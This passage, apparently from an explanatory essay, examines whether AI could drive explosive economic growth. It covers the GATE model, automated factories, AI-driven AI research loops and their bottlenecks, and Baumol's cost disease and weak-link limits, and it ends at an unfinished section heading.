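High growth during partial automation comes largely from the speed of the change, and it would end if automation stopped partway. The GATE model's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. This number measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another, and below 1 the scarce tasks limit output. At 0.6, if AI suddenly provided unlimited labour for 30 percent of tasks and people moved to the other 70 percent, output would rise by about 80 percent before any extra investment in ordinary capital. Spread over five years, that is growth of 12 to 13 percent a year, but over twenty years it is only 3 percent a year.

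In GATE's default settings, AI can do every task once a training run uses the equivalent of 10^36.5 calculations, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. That is about 60 billion times as many as the largest run at the start of 2025. The number comes from a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, based on comparisons with the brain and evolution. GATE allows values from 10^33 to 10^41.

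In GATE, an imaginary planner who knows how the economy works, rather than real investors, sets everyone's saving rate to make consumption over time as valuable as possible. GATE's starting figures for the world economy are capital of $450 trillion, output of $110 trillion a year and depreciation of 6.5 percent. With those figures in the simple formula for a fully automated economy, saving 27 percent of output, roughly the actual world rate, gives growth close to zero. A planner with GATE's default preferences would choose to save about 63 percent, and growth would be about 9 percent.

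The simulations assume that full automation is possible, even in the version where investors may doubt that AI will ever do every task. They can therefore test whether obstacles would delay explosive growth, but not whether AI will become capable enough to make such growth possible.

GATE has produced some implausible numbers. Under its default settings, the best level of investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output, when the largest announced project was a $500 billion commitment by OpenAI and its partners. The same settings give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They suggest that real investors may be spending too little on AI, but concede that investors may know about important obstacles that GATE leaves out.

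GATE holds technology outside AI constant, so its AI systems never invent a better medicine or battery, and this biases the results downwards. It also doesn't separately model robots, slow adoption or firms with market power, which biases them upwards. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth will or won't happen. That seems right, though the results are better evidence of what would follow from cheap and complete automation than of how likely such automation is.

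### Robots and factories

An economy can't grow by 30 percent a year for long on software alone. It would also need more buildings, vehicles, power stations and chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a rapid, sustained expansion of this kind an "industrial explosion". In their account, AI systems run robots that mine materials, make parts and assemble more robots and factories, with less and less human work.

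One way to estimate how fast automated factories could multiply is from how long factories take to build. Ordinary factories and power stations take one to three years, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. Suppose a set of automated factories can build an equal set in two years, and people use three-quarters of them for that purpose. The number of factories then grows by 75 percent every two years, or 32 percent a year, and doubles about every two and a half years.

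The other estimate starts from the price of a robot. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000. One that could do a $50,000-a-year job around the clock would do the work of about five people, worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity, maintenance and wear, it would pay for itself in less than six months.

No such robot exists yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. The calculation also uses today's wages, which would fall as robots took over the work, and it leaves out the building and equipment the robot would use. Suppose those cost another $400,000, roughly the value of what an American worker uses now. If labour accounts for 65 percent of the value produced, the robot, building and equipment together produce about $385,000 a year. Owners who reinvested a quarter of that would increase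 their stock by only about 10 percent a year, after wear and running costs. The stock would grow faster if they reinvested more or bought cheaper robots.

Robots would probably get cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total installed has doubled. If robots followed the same pattern while production rose from about 10,000 to a billion a year, their price would fall by about 97 percent. But solar panels are unusually simple to mass-produce, so this estimate may be too optimistic.

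MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as evidence that complex machines could in principle reproduce very quickly. They don't claim that factories would, and factories face delays that flies don't, such as getting planning permission and waiting for their inputs to be produced.

The economy could expand a great deal before it ran short of energy. People use the equivalent of about 0.01 percent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and solar farms covering less than 2 percent of the oceans could provide a hundred times as much as we use now. Materials look like a tighter limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this many solar farms would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, while known and estimated deposits hold about 6.6 billion. Miners would have to extract the rest from much poorer rock, or engineers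 would have to find a substitute. They would have to do so quickly, because if energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would reach a hundred times today's level in under 18 years.

Physical output could also grow much faster than GDP. When something becomes very cheap and people don't want much more of it, they spend a smaller share of their income on it. Farming employed a large part of the American workforce in 1900 and has since become far more productive, but it now accounts for less than 1 percent of GDP. If the same happened to manufactured goods, the number of factories could double every few years while GDP grew much more slowly.

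## Could AI that improves AI start the acceleration?

AI companies use AI to write code, run experiments and choose research ideas for their next models. If those models are better at research, they will speed up work on the models after them. This loop could start much sooner than a similar loop in robots and factories, because a company can use better software almost immediately. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think companies may automate AI research before most other work, partly because AI research is nearly all digital and has many clear measures of success.

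### The loop and its condition

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He was too confident, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress speeds up if the larger workforce outweighs the rising difficulty of finding further improvements. Researchers measure this balance with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

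Each doubling of that total takes twice as much work as the one before. If *r* is 1, the workforce has also doubled in the meantime, so the next doubling takes just as long and software improves exponentially. If *r* is above 1, the workforce has more than doubled, and the next doubling comes sooner:

time for the next doubling = 2^(1 − *r*) × time for the last one

If one doubling took a year, the next would take about 10 months with an *r* of 1.2, and about 17 months with an *r* of 0.5. In the semi-endogenous model, *r* is the ratio λ/φ, which is about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. So the software loop can accelerate on its own only if *r* is far higher for research on AI software than for research in general.

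AI that improves AI may well start the acceleration. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists estimates of *r* for several kinds of software, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for training image-recognition systems. One estimate for AI software, which also counts new abilities and allows for limited computing power, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

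The estimates fall on both sides of 1, and their ranges are wide. They come from years when people did the research and had more chips to use each year. An AI workforce with a fixed supply of chips would work under different conditions.

### Chips as well as software

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill wrote their note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They give a rough probability that each of three loops would by itself produce accelerating progress once AI had fully automated the work.

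| Loop | What AI would do | Their view of *r* | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, training data and methods | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% |
| Chip technology | Design better chips | Comfortably above 1 | 65% |
| Chip production | Use robots to build more chips and chip factories | Robustly above 1 | 80% |

For chip technology, they start from an estimate that *r* has recently been about 5. They reduce it to 3 because hardware research depends on more than human thinking, then double it because better chips also let companies train more capable models. They then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. They lower it somewhat further because experts think current chip designs are approaching physical limits. The argument for chip production is the simplest, since doubling the number of robots doubles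 the number they can build.

The fastest loop is therefore the least likely to accelerate on its own, and the likeliest one needs mines, factories and power stations.

The three researchers add the values of *r* when loops operate together. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology combined, and about 90 percent for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough by itself would be about 83 percent for the first two and 97 percent for all three. Their figures are lower because the loops could fail for the same reason. For example, all three will be weak if extra intelligence does little to help research.

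The probabilities are judgements from what the authors call a rough research note. They leave out the possibility that regulation or other human decisions slow things down, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower.

### Linked research sectors

Better software helps engineers design chips, better chips can run more AI researchers, and a richer economy can pay for more of both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) combines these links in one growth model. In the paper, "explosive" growth means any growth that is faster than exponential, whether or not it reaches 30 percent a year.

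Their model divides the economy into sectors that produce ordinary goods and services and sectors that do research on software, chips or other technology. AI can do a certain share of the tasks in each sector, and people do the rest. The model has two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

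The exact condition uses a table of numbers, or matrix, called *M*. Each entry shows how strongly one thing that can accumulate, such as software or chips, speeds up another. If a 1 percent increase in *j* raises the amount added to *i* each year by 0.4 percent, the entry *M*ᵢⱼ is 0.4. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the result as:

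ρ(*M*) > 1

Here ρ(*M*) is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a single number for the combined strength of all the loops. Suppose making software 1 percent better raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.7 percent and in chips by 0.4 percent, and making chips 1 percent better raises the yearly improvement in chips by 0.7 percent and in software by 0.4 percent. Neither field could accelerate alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But when both get 1 percent better, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1 percent, so ρ(*M*) is 1.1. Improvement then grows faster than the technology itself, so the percentage growth rate rises.

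Applying the condition to a real economy requires knowing labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each research sector, and what share of tasks AI does in each sector. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary of the work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that growth would become explosive if AI automated only 13 percent of tasks in every sector. Automating the first 8 percent would double long-run growth, and automating the next 5 percent would remove the limit on growth.

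It also matters which tasks AI takes over. Returns have diminished much more slowly in chip research than elsewhere, so automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production.

The best-known result comes from a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. The four researchers assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. Output in the model then reaches infinity, a "singularity", within six years. Automating 5 percent of tasks in every sector would be well below the 13 percent threshold, so the result depends on automating software research. As with Roodman's date of 2047, the equations would stop describing the world some time before output reached infinity.

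### What the six-year result depends on

The estimates of diminishing returns come from two studies of past research. One is the 2020 paper by Charles Jones and his colleagues on ideas getting harder to find. The other estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Both measure how much progress research produced when people did it, so applying their results to an AI workforce is an extrapolation.

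The model's most important assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, which means that a large enough supply of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for 13 percent of production costs, and then does a thousand times as much of them while everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of 1, output rises about 2.5-fold, and it rises 2.5-fold again with every further thousandfold increase. With an elasticity of 0.5, output could never rise by more than 15 percent, however much of those tasks AI did.

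The four researchers acknowledge that bottlenecks are important to the economics of AI, and that the 13 percent threshold and the six-year simulation both leave them out. They also show that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The speed of automation then matters as much as the share of tasks automated, and nobody has a good estimate of that speed.

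An economy just past the threshold might also take many decades to show anything dramatic, so the threshold doesn't give a date for rapid growth. Davidson and colleagues describe their result as "a statement about possibility". It shows that growth could start to accelerate before AI does nearly everything, as long as plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work.

### Experiments need computing power

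AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments. If a company suddenly gained a million AI researchers but no additional chips, many of them might spend their time waiting for results.

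The shortage would be worse if experiments had to grow along with the models. A company that could run 100 useful experiments at once could run only ten if its best models needed ten times as much computing power. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion under those conditions, but they don't know whether the conditions hold. Small experiments may miss problems that appear only in large models. However, researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and better researchers might learn to predict more.

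Researchers have tried to settle this by studying how AI companies split their spending between staff and chips as prices changed. If companies readily switch between the two, a large workforce should be able to manage with fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom did this research, call the findings inconclusive.

Some past software progress also seems to have depended on larger models. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. A company that stopped getting more chips might therefore find fewer improvements to its software, however many researchers it had.

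The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and an AI company with a better product can use the revenue to buy more chips. But a loop that needs new chips is limited by how fast factories and power stations can be built, so it loses much of the speed that made the software loop seem important.

### A million researchers at once

Even with unlimited chips, a company might not be able to use all its AI researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second factory can double output by copying the first, but a second research team adds almost nothing by repeating the first team's discovery. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

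Standard growth models allow for some wasted effort, but they still assume that enough researchers can improve technology as fast as one likes. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times.

He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time. An accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes to the factory at once, and software that coordinates AI agents does something similar for AI research. What happens after automation depends on how quickly these tools improve:

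- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

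AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, since they can start with the same knowledge and share results without years of training. Many more of them could therefore work together, though still not an unlimited number. One weakness of today's AI systems is that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell thinks automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, but that forecasts of when it would happen leave out the limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work together, which almost nobody has tried to measure. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period to see when extra agents stop helping.

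Having more researchers may also be a poor substitute for having more capable ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that a standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. It distinguishes efficiency, which lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computing power, from capability, which lets those AI researchers do tasks they couldn't do before. If the objection is right, efficiency gains alone are worth less than many estimates of *r* suggest.

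*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines the "generation time", which is how long it takes to go once around the loop. A singularity, in which capability reaches infinity on a definite date, requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the generation time has a fixed minimum, a singularity is impossible, however large each improvement is. Capability could still grow very quickly. Training runs can now take three months or more. If every generation took exactly three months, and successive generations were 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as capable as the one before, capability would rise about a thousandfold in a year without a singularity.

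Companies could also improve a model after its main training run instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues don't know how far such shortcuts could go.

### People still set the direction

If people still do a tenth of the research work and take as long over it as before, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. The human part might include judging which problems matter and which surprising results to follow up, an ability that AI researchers often call taste.

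There is some evidence that AI is also getting better at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research made by people and by Claude, the company's AI model. Claude models released in 2025 did better than people 50 percent of the time. By April 2026, the newer Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time. But choosing the next step in a project is easier to test than choosing which project to start, and a company could make good progress in automating the first kind of decision without being able to automate the second.

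AI may also help with some parts of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking an answer takes few resources, such as in making a program run faster. Such uneven gains could produce a spurt of progress that soon fades. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient but can't improve the other, the total computing power needed falls by only about half. Progress also stops when a process approaches its limit. A program that already uses its chips at 50 percent of their capacity can become at most twice as fast.

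These problems may not last, because AI might learn to improve the second process too, and the speed-up would then resume. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, or how much they would slow down the rest.

### What the laboratories report

Figures from AI companies show that AI is quickly taking over research work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that AI completed 1 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. It says Claude "leads" this work.

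OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests its staff find AI worth the expense.

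None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. AI could write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much if people were still slow to choose experiments and check results. The lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but that count doesn't measure discoveries.

The companies are also measuring themselves. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads. Its engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. A broader survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates can be badly wrong, and an influential experiment with early-2025 AI tools found that the tools made experienced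 programmers less productive. The tools have improved greatly since then, but repeating that experiment would give much better evidence than another survey.

Tests of AI research ability give mixed results. Models now usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

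### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to check whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They multiply three numbers:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The return to research is how fast AI software becomes more efficient, divided by how fast companies increase the people and computing power they use to improve it. Efficiency and these inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

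Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the score. For progress to accelerate by itself, those 4.5 points would have to make AI research at least twice as productive, or about 15 percent more productive per point.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was close to zero. If engineers are now four times as productive, each point has added about 9 percent to their productivity. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research only about 50 percent more productive. They conclude that this isn't yet enough to keep the acceleration going, though the feedback loop seems to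 be getting stronger.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Some researchers estimate that AI software becomes ten times as efficient each year, not three. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, below the estimated gain of 9 percent. But if engineers are only twice as productive, the gain is about 4 percent per point, below either threshold. The 9 percent figure is also an average over more than a year, so the gain from the latest models could be larger.

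The calculation also assumes that each company benefits only from its own progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that if organisations share improvements, research across the industry can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is.

Chan and colleagues agree that the loop is below the threshold and probably approaching it, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't a second estimate. The same few people have written much of this literature. Halperin worked on both the six-year simulation and Cunningham's paper, while Davidson and Korinek worked on both the simulation and Chan's paper, which also has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

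Better data exist inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast software is becoming more efficient, how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI, and how much AI contributes to actual advances. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures and allowing outside auditors to check them.

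### Faster AI and a faster economy

AI research could accelerate without the economy doing the same. The estimates of *r* and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues concern only progress in AI. The six-year simulation goes further because it also assumes that AI does some of the work in every other sector and that people invest the extra output.

Cunningham and colleagues explain the difference by dividing AI's abilities into narrow ones, which help improve AI software, and broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow abilities. AI might become extraordinarily good at programming, mathematics and other work where it can check its answers quickly, while improving slowly at work where feedback takes months or requires contact with the physical world. In biology, for example, an AI system may have to wait for a laboratory experiment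 to find out whether its idea was right.

Chan and colleagues note that even if AI were better than people at everything, slow experiments, supply chains and regulation could delay new technology. An AI company could therefore go through several generations of models in a year while most factories and hospitals were still using an old one.

But the economic loop can start before GDP growth speeds up. A single AI company can earn more from a better model and spend the money on chips and data, and this is already happening. The sums can grow very quickly for a while because AI companies are still small compared with the world economy. For the loop to continue for long, though, the rest of the economy will eventually have to grow faster to provide the money these companies need.

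Narrow progress might also turn into broad progress suddenly. An AI system tasked only with improving test scores could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep learning while they work. Such a model could learn an unfamiliar job much as a new employee does, so companies in every industry would have a reason to use it.

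## What could hold growth down even if AI is very capable?

The work that AI can't do could matter more for growth than the work it can. If machines make one part of production almost free, the other parts become the bottleneck, and output grows only as fast as people can expand or improve them. Economists call this problem Baumol's cost disease or weak links, and many of them think it will keep growth moderate even if AI becomes extremely capable.

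### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a Beethoven string quartet still takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Beethoven's time. Factory workers had become many times more productive, and their wages had risen. Concert halls had to pay musicians more too, or the musicians would have taken other jobs. Live music therefore became more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this rise in the relative cost of work that is hard to make more productive Baumol's cost disease.

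The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives modern examples. Televisions have become cheap, while health care and child care take up more of household budgets. A barista in Washington, DC, earned about $17.50 an hour plus tips, several times the average wage in India, because cafés there have to compete for workers with other employers in a rich economy.

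The disease slows growth because each industry's productivity growth counts towards the total in proportion to what people spend on it. Suppose people spend half their money on goods, where productivity grows by 10 percent a year, and half on services, where it never grows. Overall productivity grows by 5 percent a year at first. But as goods get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on them. If the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is 0.5, overall growth falls to 2.8 percent after 20 years and to less than 1 percent after 50, even though productivity in goods still grows by 10 percent a year.

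Something similar has happened to computers. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the price of computing has fallen so far that businesses spend a smaller share of their income on it than they did 25 years ago.

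### Weak links

A weak link is a task that production can't do without, however much of everything else is available. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and better engines or computers would not have saved it. Baumol was concerned with the goods people buy, while weak links are tasks within production, but the mathematics is the same because the elasticity of substitution is below 1 in both cases.

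Suppose people divide their time equally among many equally important tasks. AI then starts doing a share *s* of the tasks, without limit and at no cost, and the people who used to do them move to the rest. With *e* as the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by:

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − *e*))

If AI takes over half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. When *e* is close to zero, every product needs the tasks in fixed proportions, so output doubles. When *e* is 0.5, output quadruples, because firms can also use the free tasks to save on the scarce ones. For example, engineers might run thousands of free simulations and build fewer prototypes.

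| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity | Output multiplied by | Yearly growth if it takes 20 years | Yearly growth if it takes 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | close to 0 | 2 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Half | 0.3 | 2.7 | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Half | 0.5 | 4 | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Nine tenths | close to 0 | 10 | 12.2% | 4.7% |
| Nine tenths | 0.3 | 27 | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Nine tenths | 0.5 | 100 | 25.9% | 9.6% |

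If automation takes 20 years, the fourfold gain adds 7.2 percent a year to whatever growth the economy would have had anyway, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. It adds only 2.8 percent a year if automation takes 50 years. Once automation stops, growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

The table also shows that the last tasks to be automated matter most. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first half of tasks multiplies output by 4, and going from half to nine tenths multiplies it by another 25. Weak links can therefore hold growth down for a long time and then quite suddenly stop doing so.

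The example makes two simplifications that increase the gain. It assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them. If they can't move to those jobs at all, the exponent shrinks to −*e*/(1 − *e*), and automating half the tasks only doubles output at an elasticity of 0.5. The example also leaves out buildings and equipment. If these account for 35 percent of income and their quantity stays fixed, the example's fourfold gain falls to about 2.5-fold.

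### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Most studies of how easily machines replace workers find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the value for tasks should be lower, because those studies also reflect firms' decisions to automate more tasks. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many of them machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

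Their March 2026 draft estimates that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated 87 percent of TFP growth, because the tasks that people still did would have held output back. The finding depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation went half as fast as those estimates imply, the gap between how quickly machines and people improve shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

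They also ask what would happen if AI did certain kinds of work without limit. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Unlimited "cognitive" work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, would raise it by less than a fifth, even though they assume such work is a third of GDP. But the calculation holds everything else fixed, so the displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If they all moved successfully into the other half of human work, the same method would give a gain of nearly 50 percent.

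The two economists then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces more ideas, and ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. The results are almost the same for the first 75 years whether 3 percent of tasks always require people or machines eventually take over everything. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 in this scenario, unless some essential tasks always require people.

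The two simulations differ in the strength of the loop between ideas and output, which the paper calls Φ. When the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth eventually settles at:

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

For private business, Φ is 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent, growth therefore approaches 19 percent a year even in the cautious simulation, though this takes far longer than a century. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and anything above 1, such as the computer industry's figure of about 2, gives an explosion. Small errors in Φ therefore greatly change the forecast for the distant future but have much less effect on the next few decades.

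*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that there is nothing particularly "AI" about this model. A single stock of ideas improves every task, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves plumbing. The model also has no digital workers that firms could add by investing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts faster automation than Jones allows, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It gives his fastest path as 13 percent by that year, apparently from a later draft of his paper, so his numbers are still changing. Epoch's GATE simulation also has weak links, but it automates tasks much faster, which helps explain why Potlogea and Ho got explosive growth from it. The disagreement is mostly about how quickly the weak links disappear.

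### Can automation reach the whole economy quickly?

Two economists who expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively still doubt that GDP will follow. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and they call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth, they argue, depends on five assumptions that must all hold:

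- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent. But they aren't independent, because AI good enough to automate research would probably help automate other work too.

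One difficulty with the first assumption is that much of a rich economy consists of physical or personal work. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article in the Korea Times, predicts that AI will do little for productivity in care, construction, hospitality and personal services. It estimates that manufacturing and professions such as law and banking, where AI could help, make up roughly 20 percent of the American and British economies. Doubling productivity there would raise total output by 20 percent, or about 1.2 percent a year over 15 years. The 20 percent share seems low, since people also do office work in nearly every other industry.

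The best reply is that robots could do the physical work. If robot makers start at 10,000 capable humanoid robots a year and double production every year, they would have built about 10 million after ten years, too few to change the world economy much, but about 330 million after fifteen. Growth over Moll and Imas's period could therefore depend on whether useful robots arrive a few years earlier or later. Nobody has yet built a robot that can do most physical jobs.

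People can also work on whatever is holding output back. As other work gets cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to the bottleneck, so removing it becomes more profitable. If a shortage of electricians limits how many data centres a country can build, robot companies have a strong reason to work on wiring. Models where new ideas help every task in a fixed pattern leave this out, which is a serious weakness. But high prices have been attracting inventors to health care and education for decades, and both are still standard examples of the cost disease. Sometimes people find a way around the bottleneck instead. A quartet takes as long to play as it ever did, but a recording lets four musicians reach millions of people.

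### Will people keep spending on what machines make?

If people spend less and less on automated goods, those goods stop adding much to growth. Moll and Imas suggest the money might go instead to "messy jobs", scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because a person provides them, such as a therapist's attention. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that machines can already pour coffee well, but customers who can afford it still pay for a barista. Rich people also run out of time to enjoy what they buy, as with the comedian Jay Leno, who can drive only one of his many cars at a time.

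For most of the world, this limit is a long way off. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American level at market exchange rates. If AI helped everyone else catch up in 15 years, world output would grow by almost 13 percent a year without Americans buying anything more. But Moll and Imas's claim is about advanced economies, where people would need new things to want, such as treatments that slow ageing. If weapons got cheaper, governments competing for military power might also spend more on them, which would add to GDP without making anyone better off.

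Spending on AI has so far gone up as computing has become cheaper. *Import AI 459*, an issue of a newsletter about AI research, describes a paper that puts American spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The share of income going to computers could rise again if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. But the spending figures cover only what companies are paying for computing, and we can't tell from them whether customers will pay enough for the results.

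### Buyers, investment and cyberattacks

A fully automated economy might lack customers, because the people who lose their jobs also buy its products. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who thinks an economy built on mass-market production must decline once automation goes far enough.

But the income from selling goods still goes to someone. If it goes to machine owners, they can spend it or build more machines with it, and both count towards GDP. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that if owners only built more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. It also regards demand shortages as temporary and fixable by central banks and governments. Governments could tax the owners and give the money to everyone else, so Ford's outcome depends on governments choosing not to do this.

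A more immediate problem is whether firms will invest enough. The BIS, the international bank for central banks, puts spending on data centres, chips and related infrastructure at around 1 percent of GDP in the most exposed economies. That is enough to affect growth now, but an industrial explosion would need a large part of all output to go into new machines. The Korea Times article predicts that the current boom, which it puts at $2.4 trillion and describes as debt-fuelled, will end in a crash. Railways and the internet transformed the economy despite past crashes. But railway tracks lasted for decades, whereas chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years.

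The fourth assumption is about security. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because breaking one link can stop a whole chain. An attacker with an AI that programs better than any person might disable the financial system. Defenders will have the same AI and can often fix flaws before anyone exploits them, but hospitals and water companies run old software that is hard to replace.

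Cyberattacks would have to get steadily worse to hold growth down for long. If losses rose from nothing to 10 percent of output over ten years, growth would be about one percentage point a year lower. If they then stayed at 10 percent, they would no longer affect the growth rate. A single attack that destroyed trust in digital payments could do much more damage, and no growth model can estimate how likely that is.

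### Does research have to speed up too?

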